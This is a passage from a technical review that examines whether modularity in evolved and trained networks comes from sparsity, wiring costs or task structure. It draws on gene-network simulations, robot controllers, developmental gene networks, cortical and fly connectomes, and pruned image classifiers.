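This does not show whether the task also made the networks more modular than sparsity alone would. Most sparse networks have clusters of some kind, so sparsity might determine how high Q is while the task determines which pixels end up in which cluster. The task also had no visible effect on its own, since the performance-only networks received the same two halves and never separated them.

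Clune and colleagues also tested logic problems with more clearly separate parts. In one, the network had ten inputs and five outputs, and each output had to compute whether exactly one of its own two inputs was on. The five problems share no inputs or outputs, so they need no connections between them. With a connection cost, networks evolved separate modules for the five problems in nearly every run, but without one they almost never did. The results were similar for a second problem, in which tests of this kind were nested.

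The layout favoured this outcome because each output sat directly above the midpoint of its two inputs, so a length cost would favour joining them whatever the task. But the layout cannot explain why the performance-only networks stayed entangled. Connections between unrelated problems can persist if other connections cancel their effects, and selection for performance alone does not favour removing them.

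### Why a second pattern of activity matters

Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010) simulated gene networks that became more modular without a connection cost. Each network had ten genes that regulated one another. At every step, a gene added up the signals from its regulators, and the sign of the total determined whether it was active at the next step. After a few steps, the network could settle into a stable pattern of activity. Selection favoured networks that returned to a target pattern even when some genes started in the wrong state.

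For the first 500 generations, networks were selected to produce one target pattern of gene states. For the next 1,500, they also had to produce a second pattern from different starting states, as a single genome does in two types of cell. Five genes had the same state in both patterns, and five had different states. Modularity rose in most of the 200 populations and stayed at its new level for at least 10,000 more generations. It did not rise under selection for only one pattern or without selection.

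We can work out why the second pattern matters by writing an active gene as 1 and an inactive gene as −1. In the first pattern, let W be the total signal that a gene receives from its own group, either the constant genes or the switching ones, and let X be the total from the other group. The gene's next state is the sign of W + X. In the second pattern, every switching gene has reversed. A constant gene then receives W − X and has to keep its sign, while a switching gene receives X − W and has to change its sign. Both requirements reduce to the same condition:

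$$|W| > |X|$$

A gene's own group has to affect it more strongly than the other group does. Cross-connections are still possible. If a gene has two regulators in the other group with equal and opposite effects, X is zero and they do no harm. But if one of the two starts in the wrong state, their effects add up instead of cancelling.

The same arithmetic explains the result of a control in which the two patterns differed in every gene. Networks that could produce both patterns evolved in every population, but modularity did not rise. When every gene reverses, every total changes sign. A network that holds the first pattern therefore also holds the second without any change to its wiring, unless some total is exactly zero.

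Modularity rose when the patterns differed in three genes or seven, and also for randomly chosen pairs of patterns. Adding a third pattern raised it further and increased the number of modules. Some pairs of genes changed together across the first two patterns but not the third. These pairs were increasingly likely to share a module until selection for the third pattern began, when the likelihood dropped abruptly.

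Throughout these runs, the mutation rule pushed every gene towards having two or three regulators, so a change in density probably contributed little to the rise in modularity. Sparsity also does not easily explain the match between modules and patterns, for the same reason as in the retina networks.

### One pattern, then two, at different densities

In 2018, Espinosa-Soto repeated this design with a mutation rule that let him choose the density. Each gene drifted towards a set number of regulators, so that networks had between about 20 and 70 of their 100 possible connections. The main experiment had four steps:

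1. Generate random networks until one can produce pattern I, and fill a population with 200 copies of it.
2. Select for pattern I for 2,000 generations. Each network controls 100 cells, and in each cell every gene has a 5 per cent chance of starting in the wrong state.
3. Select for both patterns for 8,000 generations. Half of the cells have to produce pattern I and half pattern II, in which genes 1 to 5 keep their states and genes 6 to 10 switch.
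4. At the end of each stage, take one of the fittest networks and calculate the z-score of its Q for the fixed partition into genes 1 to 5 and genes 6 to 10.

He first ran this in 500 populations with about 30 connections per network, and 475 of them adapted to both stages. After selection for one pattern, the mean z-score was −0.14 with a standard deviation of 1.01, almost exactly what random networks would give. After selection for both patterns, the mean was 2.57, and connections that had been spread evenly over all pairs of genes were concentrated within the two groups.

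The networks did not lose connections along the way. Espinosa-Soto repeated the experiment at six densities and compared the number of connections in the adapted networks with the number that mutation alone would produce:

| Connections expected without selection | Mean connections after selection for both patterns | Populations that adapted, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21.4 | 485 |
| 30 | 30.1 | 475 |
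| 40 | 39.7 | 459 |
| 50 | 50.3 | 441 |
| 60 | 60.8 | 391 |
| 70 | 70.6 | 293 |

The mutation rule might have kept these numbers steady even if selection was pushing them down, so he ran another version in which a mutating gene was equally likely to gain or lose a regulator, however many it had. Without selection, these networks had 49.6 connections on average. They had 56.4 after selection for one pattern and 59.7 after selection for both, so they became slightly denser while their modularity z-score rose from −0.08 to 1.88.

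This result is hard to reconcile with a strict form of the modularity–sparsity hypothesis, in which any rise in modularity is caused by a rise in sparsity. It is easier to reconcile with the narrower claim that a connection cost increases modularity by making networks sparse, because this experiment had no connection cost.

### How modular the dense networks became

At the highest density, the mean z-score rose from 0.07 to 1.29. Espinosa-Soto calls this increase substantial and bases his claim that modularity can evolve without sparsity on it. The increase is statistically clear, but the wiring changed little.

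If we place 30 connections at random among the 100 possible places, half of which lie inside the two groups, about 15 will fall inside, with a standard deviation of about 2.3. A z-score of 2.57 therefore means about six more inside than expected by chance, or 21 of 30. With 70 connections, we expect 35 inside. The standard deviation is again about 2.3, because placing 70 connections at random is the same as choosing 30 places at random to leave empty. A z-score of 1.29 then means about three more inside than expected by chance, or 38 of 70.

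In both cases, the most modular arrangement possible has 15 more connections inside the groups than expected by chance. The sparser networks had about two-fifths of that excess and the denser ones about a fifth. Raw Q for the fixed partition was about 0.20 in the sparser networks and 0.04 in the denser ones. A biologist who saw the wiring diagram of a network with 38 connections inside the groups and 32 between them would probably not call it modular.

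These dense networks still had to meet the condition |W| > |X|, at least approximately. Since a typical gene had nearly as many regulators outside its group as inside, it must have met the condition mainly through the signs of the connections. Regulators inside the group pushed the gene in the same direction, while the effects of those outside it largely cancelled out. Q is calculated without the signs, so it does not measure this kind of independence between groups.

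Dense networks also adapted less often, evidently because high density makes it harder to evolve a network that handles both patterns. At the highest density, only 293 of the 500 populations reached the required fitness, and the z-score of 1.29 describes only those. Including the unsuccessful populations gave qualitatively similar results, so this selection does not create the effect.

### Sparsity as an amplifier

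To change density alone, Espinosa-Soto selected for both patterns over 20,000 generations and changed the mutation rule halfway through, which reduced the expected number of connections from 40 to 20. The mean z-score rose from 2.17 to 2.89. By the same conversion as before, the share of connections inside the groups rose from about 25 of 40 to about 16 of 20.

The rise is not simply a result of how the z-score scales with density. For this division, a ten-gene network with 20 connections can reach a z-score of only about 5, compared with about 8 for one with 40 connections. The sparser networks scored higher even though their maximum possible score was lower.

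When he made the same change under selection for pattern I alone, the z-score did not rise. It was −0.44 before and −0.63 after, so the networks were slightly less modular than random ones at both densities. The theory predicts no particular grouping for a single pattern, so these scores are for the best division and are not directly comparable with those for two patterns. Even so, sparsity strengthened modularity beyond chance only when the task already favoured it.

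Noise in the starting states also increased modularity. In another set of runs under selection for both patterns, the chance that a gene started in the wrong state was raised halfway through from 1 to 5 per cent, and the mean z-score rose from 2.01 to 2.64, nearly as large an effect as halving the number of connections. Sparsity does not explain this increase, since in separate runs at three noise levels the mean number of connections stayed between about 29 and 31. A likely reason is that cross-connections which cancel when every gene starts correctly can cause errors when one does not. Modularity also rose without noise, but by less.

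The amplifying effect of sparsity appeared in every variant Espinosa-Soto tried. He changed the threshold at which genes switch on, let connections have continuous strengths, and used patterns that differed in three or seven genes. Among networks of 16 genes, those with about 48 connections became more modular than those with about 80.

### When modules fail to take over

The effect of a second pattern also depends on how the simulation selects networks. *Why don't the modules dominate* reconstructs the 2010 model with more standard evolutionary algorithms. The first algorithm copied the ten best networks unchanged into each new generation and chose parents in small contests, and modularity fell after the second pattern was added. Modularity rose again when both features were removed.

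Other details of the simulation also affected modularity. The networks ended with a Q of about 0.20 for the predicted division when parents exchanged no genes, as in the original model, and 0.34 when parents exchanged genes in a way that kept the two groups intact. Copying the ten best networks lowered Q from 0.34 to 0.27, and testing networks on the same starting states in every generation, rather than new ones, lowered it to 0.29.

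The fittest networks were often not the most modular. Across the 1,500 generations of selection for both patterns, the least modular of the fittest networks had a mean fitness of 0.950 and a Q of 0.17, while the fittest of the most modular networks had a mean fitness of 0.948 and a Q of 0.50. The result was the same, with a larger difference in fitness, when networks of 15 genes had to produce seven patterns.

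Yet when the experimenters deleted every cross-connection from 40 of the fit but less modular networks, 24 became fitter. The evidence is modest, because if deletion were as likely to help as to hurt, there would be about a 13 per cent chance of 24 or more improving. But it suggests that many of these networks did not need their cross-connections, which evolution had not removed.

One suggested reason why modules did not emerge reliably is that fitness was measured on 75 random starting states that changed every generation, so chance could hide a small improvement. But modules did not emerge reliably when the states stayed the same either, apparently because populations got stuck among equally fit networks. Selection against cross-connections seems to be real but weak in this model, so other influences, such as density, noise or the choice of algorithm, could easily strengthen or suppress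 its effect.

### Scoring every node or only the output

Espinosa-Soto concludes that sparsity is neither sufficient nor necessary for modularity in gene regulatory networks, but that it amplifies the effect of selection for several activity patterns. The claim that sparsity is not sufficient rests mainly on data from real gene networks. The simulations support it, since networks selected for one pattern were no more modular than expected by chance, but the z-score excludes any modularity that sparsity produces by itself.

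The claim that sparsity is not necessary holds in these simulations only in a weak sense, because the wiring changed so little in the densest networks. It also appears at first to conflict with the retina results, where networks with two separate problems to solve never separated them unless connections had a cost.

A difference between the tasks could explain this. In the gene model, selection scores the state of every gene in both patterns, so the condition |W| > |X| applies to each node. In the retina task, selection scores only the output, so the hidden nodes can mix left and right pixels in any way that still lets the last node recover the right answer. A cross-connection that would be harmful in a gene network can therefore be harmless in a retina network, where something else, such as a connection cost, has to remove it.

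Goals that keep switching between combinations of the same subproblems also produce modularity. According to Espinosa-Soto, these modules disappear abruptly when the switching stops, whereas modules produced by two permanent patterns persist. Clune and colleagues found that switching goals and a connection cost together produced more modularity than the cost alone (p = 3 × 10⁻⁵), so here too the task and the cost reinforced each other.

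It is uncertain how far the gene-network results extend to real cells. The lowest density that Espinosa-Soto tested was about 0.2, while the gene networks of bacteria and yeast have densities below 0.01. At that density, a network of ten genes would have at most one connection. Testing sparsity as an amplifier at such low densities would therefore take simulations with hundreds of genes, and he says simulating very large networks took too much computation.

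## Swimming robots and biological networks

In the experiments described so far, networks evolved inside a computer. Other evidence comes from physical robots, whose controllers Livingston and colleagues evolved under selection, and from the wiring of living cells and brains. Researchers can't rerun the evolution of a brain, but they can compare its modularity with that of equally sparse random networks.

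### Evolving controllers for swimming robots

The robots, called Tadros, were round plastic food containers that swam on the surface of the water by flapping a tail. Each test took place in a tank three metres wide with one lamp above its centre. A Tadro started at the edge and had five minutes to gather light, which a sensor on top of its hull recorded. Its fitness was the average amount of light it gathered in two tests, one starting with the robot facing the lamp and the other with it facing away.

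Two more light sensors fed a controller network with six hidden nodes and two outputs, one for how fast the tail flapped and one for how sharply it turned the robot. Hidden nodes could also send signals to each other and to themselves. The network therefore had 60 possible connections: 12 from the sensors, 36 among the hidden nodes and 12 to the outputs. Each had a weight of −1, 0 or 1, where 0 means no connection. The first ten controllers had random weights, so on average about 40 of the 60 connections were present.

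Each of the ten generations had ten controllers. The best one passed into the next generation unchanged, and the parents of the other nine were chosen at random, with fitter controllers more likely to be picked. Each connection in an offspring had a 3 per cent chance of mutating. Selection did not penalise connections. Livingston and colleagues still predicted that sparsity and modularity would both rise if some of the random starting networks were sparse, because they expected a sparse and modular controller to steer best.

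Mean fitness doubled, but neither sparsity nor modularity (Q) showed a trend. Sparsity stayed between 0.30 (42 connections) and 0.43 (34 connections), and Q stayed between 0.02 and 0.13. Across all 100 controllers, sparsity and Q were positively correlated (r = 0.41).

Livingston and colleagues then asked which traits selection had acted on within each generation. They regressed fitness on Q and on the sparsity of different parts of the network. The coefficient for each trait is called its selection gradient. The largest gradients were on the sparsity of the connections to the two motor outputs, and these were strongly positive in generation 7 and strongly negative in generation 8. The gradient on Q did not exceed those on sparsity in any generation. They concluded that selection had acted on sparsity and that modularity evolved as a by-product of its correlation with sparsity. They call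 this "strong evidence" for the modularity–sparsity hypothesis.

### Was modularity a by-product?

Q did not rise over the ten generations, so there was no increase in modularity for sparsity to explain. Sparsity did not rise either. The densest and sparsest Tadro controllers differed by only eight connections, and even the sparsest had more than half of the possible ones. The experiment therefore never produced the condition under which the by-product hypothesis predicts more modules. The control with biased mutation in the retina experiments had the same weakness.

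The correlation between sparsity and Q would probably appear without selection, because sparser random networks have a higher optimised Q. Under Reichardt and Bornholdt's formula, the modularity expected by chance in networks of a fixed size should rise by about a third as sparsity goes from 0.30 to 0.43. Livingston and colleagues did not report how strongly sparsity and Q correlate in random controllers of the same design. That comparison needs only a computer, and without it we can learn little about evolution from the correlation of 0.41.

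The p-value for the correlation (below 0.001) also depends on the 100 controllers being independent, but they were relatives. All ten robots in the last generation descended from two of the first ten, seven from one and three from the other. The best final robot shared 90 per cent of its connections and weights with its first-generation ancestor. If the 100 controllers carried only as much information as 20 independent ones, a correlation of 0.41 would not be significant at the 5 per cent level.

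Shared descent also makes the selection gradients harder to interpret. The ancestor of the seven had no connections to the output for flapping speed. A random controller has a (1/3)⁶, or one in 729, chance of this, so the trait probably entered the population once, by luck. When selection later favoured robots with few connections to that output, it may have been favouring one family over another for any difference between them. Each generation also had only ten robots from which to estimate the effects of several correlated traits, which may be why the gradients changed sign from one generation to the next.

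That trait also fits badly with the by-product account. In a regression over all 100 controllers, sparser connections to the turning output were associated with a higher Q, but sparser connections to the speed output, which the most successful family had, were associated with a slightly lower Q.

A programming fault may explain why sparse motor connections were useful. The robots stored each node's value as a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. A hidden node connected to itself can keep adding to its own value, and if it adds 250, the largest sensor reading, at every step, it passes the limit on the 132nd step. The values then overflowed and swung between extremes. Only one random controller in 729 has no hidden node connected to itself, so the fault probably affected all 100. A robot could protect one motor output from this noise by having no connections to it, in which case the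 tail flapped at full speed. Livingston and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the successful family's advantage. If they are right, selection favoured sparse connections to that output because they worked around the fault, and controllers without the fault might not need them.

The noise also made fitness hard to measure. When Livingston and colleagues tested the best evolved robot 20 more times, the standard deviation of its scores was 74 per cent of their mean. For the 20 tests of the ten first-generation controllers, it was only 50 per cent. Each robot's fitness came from two tests, so luck must have decided many choices of parents. The robots did respond to light, since the turning signal still depended measurably on the sensors, and mean fitness rose. But with this much noise, selection could act only weakly on any feature of the wiring.

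For comparison, Livingston and colleagues built a controller by hand with only four connections. One chain ran from the left sensor to the turning output, and a separate chain ran from the right sensor to the speed output, giving a sparsity of 0.93 and a Q of 0.5. On average, it gathered nearly twice as much light as the best evolved robot did in its best trial, and its scores varied much less. A sparse, modular controller can therefore work well. However, the hand-built controller also has no connections among its hidden nodes, so it avoids the overflow, which may explain its advantage.

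Evolution had no realistic chance of reaching the hand-built design. A controller with 40 connections would have to lose 36 of them, but a line of descent undergoes at most about 16 mutations in nine rounds of reproduction. Mutation was also equally likely to produce each weight, which keeps about two-thirds of the connections present unless selection removes them. Livingston and colleagues expect that a longer run would move towards the hand-built design, but nobody has tested this. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence for or against the modularity–sparsity hypothesis.

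### Twelve gene networks

Real gene networks offer a more direct test of whether sparsity is sufficient. If it is, their z-scores should scatter around zero. Espinosa-Soto calculated the z-scores of twelve networks that control development, such as those that determine the organs of a flower or the cell types of the pancreas. The networks have 5 to 94 nodes and 13 to 209 connections.

All twelve z-scores were positive, ranging from 0.39 to 11.26. If positive and negative scores were equally likely, this would happen about once in 4,096 samples. But only six of the scores exceeded 1.96, the usual threshold for significance at the 5 per cent level.

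The z-score shows whether a network is more modular than chance, but not how much of its Q chance would supply. Two of the networks show how widely this varies:

| Network | Nodes | Connections | Q | Mean Q of random copies | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final development of B cells (immune cells) | 22 | 39 | 0.381 | 0.366 | 0.39 |
| Flower organs in the plant *Arabidopsis* | 15 | 43 | 0.318 | 0.223 | 2.90 |

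The B-cell network has a higher Q than the flower network, but random copies of it reach 96 per cent of that Q, so its modules could easily be due to chance. Random copies of the flower network reach only 70 per cent of its Q, and the remaining 30 per cent is probably too much to be chance. Across all twelve networks, random copies reach 53 to 96 per cent of the original's Q, with a median of about 80. So we would expect most of the raw modularity in these networks from their sparsity and degrees alone, but nearly all of them are somewhat more modular than that.

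Differences in raw Q between gene networks can be almost entirely due to density. The network for vascular bundles (the vessels of a plant) has 22 nodes and 35 connections, and the one for lymphoid and myeloid cells (types of blood cell) has 21 nodes and 68 connections. The first has twice the Q of the second, 0.49 compared with 0.24. The mean Q of their random copies differs by about the same factor, at 0.43 and 0.22, and the two z-scores are similar, at 1.5 and 1.1.

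The z-scores can mislead in the opposite way when networks differ in size. The sea urchin network has 79 nodes and a z-score of 11.26, while the *Arabidopsis* root network has 11 nodes and a z-score of 4.59. Yet Q exceeds the random mean by almost the same amount in both, about 0.17 for the sea urchin and 0.18 for *Arabidopsis*. The sea urchin network has the higher z-score because Q varies less among large random networks.

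### How the sample was chosen

Espinosa-Soto took his networks from twelve modelling studies supported by experiments, reasoning that a model that correctly reproduces a developmental process probably includes all the critical genes and connections. The studies cover plants, an insect, a nematode worm, a sea urchin and mammals. He does not say why he chose these twelve from the many available, and three of them concern blood or immune cells, so their networks may share genes.

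Modellers also choose which genes to include in a network, usually ones known to act together. These networks are therefore much denser than a whole-genome network, and one has more than half of the possible connections. If researchers had studied connections within known pathways more thoroughly than those between pathways, the published networks would look more modular than the real ones.

Espinosa-Soto edited some of the networks before measuring them. From the sea urchin network, he left out factors that are present everywhere in the embryo. From the network for macrophages (another type of immune cell), he left out "housekeeping" factors, which cells need for basic upkeep. Such factors might well connect several modules, so leaving them out could make a network more modular. These two networks have the highest z-scores of the twelve, but they are also the two largest. Their size is enough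 to explain at least part of the difference, so the effect of the editing is uncertain.

Every network in the sample can settle into several stable patterns of gene activity. This fits the explanation Espinosa-Soto favours, because modules in his simulations evolved under selection for a second pattern. But the sample has no networks with only one pattern for comparison. A stronger test would include some and check whether their z-scores are near zero.

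The content of the modules gives some independent evidence that sparsity is not the whole explanation. The best division of the *Arabidopsis* flower network has three modules. The first contains the genes that determine whether a growing tip becomes a flower, and the second contains those that determine whether reproductive organs or the outer parts of the flower form. The third concerns whether the B-class genes are active, as they are in petals and stamens. Each module therefore corresponds to a choice between patterns of activity, and sparsity alone would not produce this correspondence.

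It is unclear whether other cellular networks follow the same rule. According to Espinosa-Soto, metabolic networks are also more modular than equally sparse random networks. Bacterial species from less stable environments tend to have more modular metabolic networks, as the theory of changing goals predicts, but networks from flies and mammals do not show the same pattern.

### Modularity in the human cortex

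The case for connection costs is strongest in brains, but brains provide weaker evidence for the sparsity argument, because comparing them with random networks of the same density does not separate the effect of sparsity from that of short wiring.

Samu, Seth and Nowotny (2014), in *Influence of Wiring Cost on the Large-Scale Architecture of Human Cortical Connectivity*, separated the effects of sparsity and wiring cost. They used a map of the human cortex with 998 regions and 17,865 connections, a density of 0.036, which another group had made from brain scans of five people. They produced three sets of 20 random networks by repeatedly exchanging the ends of connections, so that every region kept the same number of connections.

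In the first set, they allowed any exchange. In the second, they allowed only exchanges that kept each region's total connection length at or below its original value, so the lengths stayed almost the same as in the real cortex. In the third, every exchange had to reduce the length.

| Network | Mean connection length | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Human cortex | 27.6 mm | 0.558 |
| Random, same density and degrees | 76.0 mm | 0.087 |
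| Random, same density, degrees and wiring length | 27.5 mm | 0.477 |
| Random, same density and degrees, shorter wiring | 19.4 mm | 0.567 |

Density and degrees account for 0.087 of the cortex's Q, or about 16 per cent. Matching wiring length as well raises this to 85 per cent. The cortex is still about four standard deviations more modular than the length-matched networks, but it is more than 150 standard deviations above the mean for networks matched only on density and degrees. The usual comparison, with networks of the second kind, therefore greatly exaggerates how much modularity is left for function to explain.

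The contrast with the gene networks arises because chance modularity depends mainly on mean degree. The cortex map is sparser than nine of the twelve gene networks, but each of its regions has about 36 connections, whereas the gene networks have two or three connections per gene. Reichardt and Bornholdt's formula predicts a Q of about 0.16 for an unweighted random network with the cortex's number of nodes and connections. The 0.087 in the table is lower, possibly because the search algorithm missed the best divisions, but both values are far below 0.558.

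The density of a brain network also depends on how researchers divide the brain into nodes. When Samu and colleagues used a coarser map of the same cortex, with 66 regions, the density rose from 0.036 to 0.27. At both resolutions, the cortex was more modular than expected from its wiring length, and they found a similar result in a single hemisphere.

The length-matched networks share about half of their connections with the real cortex, so part of their modularity might be left over from the original. However, they share almost as many with each other, which suggests that the limit on length largely determines this half. A more serious problem is that the comparison treats the position of every region as fixed. If evolution placed regions close together because they worked together, the short wiring would be partly a result of the modules, and matching its length would remove some of the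 effect of function.

The brain scans may also distort the result. They trace bundles of fibres from the movement of water in the brain, and the tracing is less reliable where fibres cross or turn sharply. It is also biased towards detecting short connections, according to *The modular organization of human anatomical brain networks* (Betzel, Medaglia and colleagues, 2017). A map with too many short connections would make both the cortex and its length-matched copies look more modular than they should.

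Betzel and colleagues show why a matched comparison is necessary. They built six artificial networks of the same density, three with built-in modules and three without. Two of the networks without modules, a regular lattice and a network whose connections depended only on distance, had a higher Q than the networks with two and four modules. Only the network with eight modules had a higher Q than either.

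They then replaced the degree-based expectation in Q with an estimate of how likely two regions are to be connected given the distance between them, using one parameter for the overall density and another for the penalty on length. A module then had to contain more connections than distance would predict. This method still found modules in the brains of 30 adults, and the modules were consistent from person to person. They were spread across the brain, unlike the compact modules that the standard method finds. Long connections therefore have a modular arrangement that a cost on length does not explain.

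### Worms, flies and the limits of short wiring

In the nematode *C. elegans*, modules and wiring length seem less closely related. *Mesoscopic organization reveals the constraints governing C. elegans nervous system* (2009) found that the worm's network is more modular than random networks with the same degrees. But its modules are not compact, and they do not match the ganglia, which are clusters of cell bodies. The paper takes this as evidence that short wiring is not the main factor determining which neurons connect, although earlier work had found wiring cost to be decisive for where the neurons sit.

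Modular networks also do not necessarily have short wiring. Kim and Kaiser (2014) found in *From Caenorhabditis elegans to the Human Connectome* that the networks formed by the worm's neurons and by the fibre tracts of the human brain had a shorter total wiring length than other networks of similar modularity. A preference for short connections must therefore have acted in some way that Q does not measure. Livingston and colleagues report Kim and Kaiser's Q for the human brain as 0.26, less than half of what Samu and colleagues found, so raw Q is hard to compare even between maps of the same organ.

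Researchers have mapped the whole fruit fly brain at the level of single neurons. *The exponential distance rule based network model predicts topology* (Péntek and Ercsey-Ravasz, 2024) found that the number of neurons falls exponentially with the length of their fibres, and that a random model with this rule reproduces many properties of the network between brain regions. *Modularity, Hierarchical Flows and Symmetry of the Drosophila Connectome* (2024) grouped the neurons of the central brain by how signals would flow between them, and found modules that connect distant neurons and extend across the brain. Both results can be true because a distance rule can hold on average while some modules depend on exceptions to it.

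The importance of distance also varies within a single brain. *Inferring Latent Geometries in Weighted Spatio-Functional Networks* (2026) fitted a model in which wiring depends on both distance and function. On a scale where a higher number means a larger role for function, the fly's optic lobes, which process vision, scored about 0.19, and its antennal lobes, which process smell, about 0.79. A cost on length would therefore explain more of the wiring in the optic lobes than in the antennal lobes.

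None of these fly studies compares the modularity of the brain with that of networks matched for both density and length. Salova and Kovács (2024), in *Combined topological and spatial constraints are required to capture the structure*, suggest that such a comparison should match degrees too. In flies, mice and humans, models based only on distance did not reproduce the wide spread of degrees, and models based only on degrees did not reproduce the spatial structure. Models with both constraints also predicted features that were not built into them. The test by Samu and colleagues is the most informative so far because all three sets of networks they built keep the degrees.

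### Are connections expensive enough?

The independent researcher John Wentworth doubts that connection costs are the main cause of modularity across biology. He argues that if these costs were a tight constraint, connections would use a large fraction of an organism's resources, and in most organisms they do not. A bacterium, for example, uses few resources to make a signalling molecule because it needs few copies of it. He also argues that the mechanism depends on a delicate balance between the cost and the benefit of connections. Modularity occurs in nearly all organisms and at many levels of organisation, so he expects its cause to be less delicate.

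The simulations provide mixed evidence on the argument about balance. The strength of the connection cost mattered little in the retina experiments but a great deal for Bernatskiy and Bongard's robots when they started from dense networks.

Selection depends on fitness relative to other organisms, which weakens the argument about budgets. In a large population, a connection that uses a thousandth of the budget can still be selected against if it has no benefit. But a cost this small would remove only connections that are nearly useless. Making a network as sparse as the retina networks with the lowest connection costs would also require removing connections that help a little, which takes a larger cost.

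Wentworth accepts that connection costs may be a major cause of modularity in the human brain, and the evidence supports this. According to *The Wiring Economy Principle*, the wiring cost of the human brain, averaged over 14 people, is much lower than that of almost any random network with the same connection strengths, even when the random networks also have the same degrees. Together with the cortex results of Samu and colleagues, this makes a cost on length a plausible source of most of the brain's modularity. The evidence supports the sparsity argument much less, because density and degrees explained only about a sixth of the cortex's Q.

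In gene networks, the objection weakens the case for a connection cost more than the case for sparsity. Espinosa-Soto points out that random genetic change destroys connections between genes more easily than it creates them, so gene networks can become sparse even without a connection cost. Mutations that multiply connection strengths have a similar effect in Friedlander and colleagues' model. Sparsity could then still amplify selection for modules, as it did in Espinosa-Soto's simulations.

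Even in the brain, wiring cost is not the only pressure on the network. *The Wiring Economy Principle* used two algorithms to rewire the brain's network, and both lowered its wiring cost, mostly by replacing connections between the hemispheres with connections to regions below the cortex. The rewired networks had much longer paths between regions. A model that rewards only short wiring would leave out part of what shaped the brain's modules.

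## Neural networks trained or tuned under sparsity and wiring costs

Most artificial neural networks learn by gradient descent rather than evolution. Gradient descent changes each weight in small steps, in the direction that lowers the error. A connection cost becomes a penalty added to the error. Under this penalty, a network can lose a connection gradually, as Friedlander and colleagues' networks did under the product rule, while its other weights adjust. Researchers can also make a network sparse by pruning it, which means deleting connections, usually the weakest, late in training.

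### Pruned image classifiers

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 nodes to classify small images of handwritten digits or clothing. They pruned away 90 per cent of the connections during the second half of training, because pressure to have few connections might explain modules in biology.

They measured modularity with the normalised cut (n-cut) instead of Q. An algorithm divides the nodes into 12 clusters. Each cluster has some share of its nodes' total connection weight leading to other clusters, and the n-cut is the sum of these 12 shares. A lower n-cut means a more modular network. Dividing it by 12 gives the average share of weight that leaves a cluster.

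For comparison, they shuffled the weights within each layer of a trained network 50 times. The copies have the same density and the same weights, in random places, so they show how modular the network would be from sparsity and the spread of its weights alone. Before training, the networks had an n-cut of about 10.3. These are the results after pruning, for networks trained on digits and for two controls with random images:

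| Training | n-cut of trained networks | Mean n-cut of shuffled copies | Runs more modular than all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Digits, with dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Digits, with an L2 penalty | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Digits, with an L1 penalty | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Random images the networks could not learn | 9.34 | 9.33 | 0 of 10 |
| Random images the networks memorised | 8.75 | 9.15 | 10 of 10 |

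In the first row, training lowered the n-cut by about 1.4, and the shuffled copies account for about 1.1 of that. Sparsity and the spread of weights therefore explain roughly four-fifths of the rise in modularity. With dropout, which switches off random nodes during training, they explain a little over half. Even after training, the networks are not very modular, since 74 per cent of a cluster's weight leads outside it in the first row and 70 per cent in the second.

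The two controls, both trained on images of random pixels with random labels, separate the effect of sparsity from that of learning. When there were too many images to memorise, pruning still lowered the n-cut from 10.29 to 9.34, but the networks were no more modular than their shuffled copies, as the sparsity argument predicts for networks that have only become sparse. When there were few enough images to memorise, all ten networks were more modular than every shuffled copy. Evidently, gradient descent and pruning arrange connections into modules only when the network learns something.

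Unlike the random copies used for the z-score, the shuffled networks do not keep each node's number of connections, so uneven degrees may explain some of the excess modularity. A stricter shuffle kept the pruned wiring diagram and moved only the remaining weights. The trained networks were also more modular than these copies, and the copies were more modular than fully shuffled networks, so both the choice of connections and their strengths contributed.

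The result did not hold when Filan and colleagues pruned small convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, and treated each filter channel as a node. On average, these networks were less modular than their shuffled copies in all eight conditions, and none of the 40 runs was more modular than all 50 copies. Six large, unpruned networks trained on ImageNet photographs were each more modular than at least 99 of 100 copies, although their n-cut was only about 1 to 7 per cent lower than the copies' mean. Sparsity is therefore not enough to make a trained network more modular than chance, and a network can be slightly more modular than chance without it.

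### Splitting the image in two

Filan and colleagues also built a task much like the retina task, using images with two digits side by side. In one version, both halves showed the same digit and the network had to name it. In the other, the digits were unrelated and the network had to report the last digit of their sum, so it could process the halves separately before combining them.

After pruning, networks trained on the same-digit version had an n-cut 0.11 below the mean of their shuffled copies, while those trained on the version with separate halves had an n-cut 0.72 below. Both groups were pruned to the same density, so the task must have caused the difference. The effect was much weaker with images of clothing, where the gaps were 0.35 and 0.41 respectively, and the raw n-cut was slightly worse for the task with separate halves.

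These scores do not show whether the two halves of the image ended up in different clusters. The algorithm looked for 12 clusters. When Filan and colleagues looked for only two in networks trained on ordinary images, no network was significantly more modular than its copies. The results therefore support an effect of the task on structural modularity but do not test functional modularity.

### Penalties on weight and on length

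The closest equivalent of a cost on the number of connections is the L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of all the weights. It pulls every weight towards zero with the same force, however small the weight, so a connection remains only if it reduces the error enough to offset the pull.

In the table's L1 result, the shuffled copies' n-cut of 2.72 is probably misleading, so its gap from the trained networks' 10.06 is weaker evidence against the sparsity argument than it looks. An L1 penalty leaves a few strong weights among many that are nearly zero. Shuffling scatters the strong ones, so a copy can break up into small groups that are almost disconnected from the rest, which the n-cut counts as excellent clusters. Filan and colleagues similarly found near-zero scores in some networks with an L2 penalty (on squared weights) because small groups had effectively separated, and they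 retrained those networks.

The effect of an L1 penalty also depended on the task. In another experiment, a network received two numbers and had to compute 512 polynomials, all built from the same eight terms. The pruned L1 networks had an n-cut of 6.67, against 8.47 for their copies, and all five runs were more modular than every copy. However, their error was much larger than that of networks trained without the penalty.

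A length cost pulls harder on long connections. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, gave every node a position and added this penalty to the error:

$$\lambda \sum d\,|w|$$

Here w is a connection's weight, d is its length and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The length d is a constant A times the sideways distance, plus a fixed distance between layers. If A is zero, every connection between layers has the same length and the penalty is an ordinary L1 penalty. In the experiments with formulas, A was 2 and the distance between layers was 0.1, so a connection running the full width of the network was penalized about 20 times as heavily as one running straight up. The method also swaps the positions of two nodes in a layer whenever that shortens the wiring.

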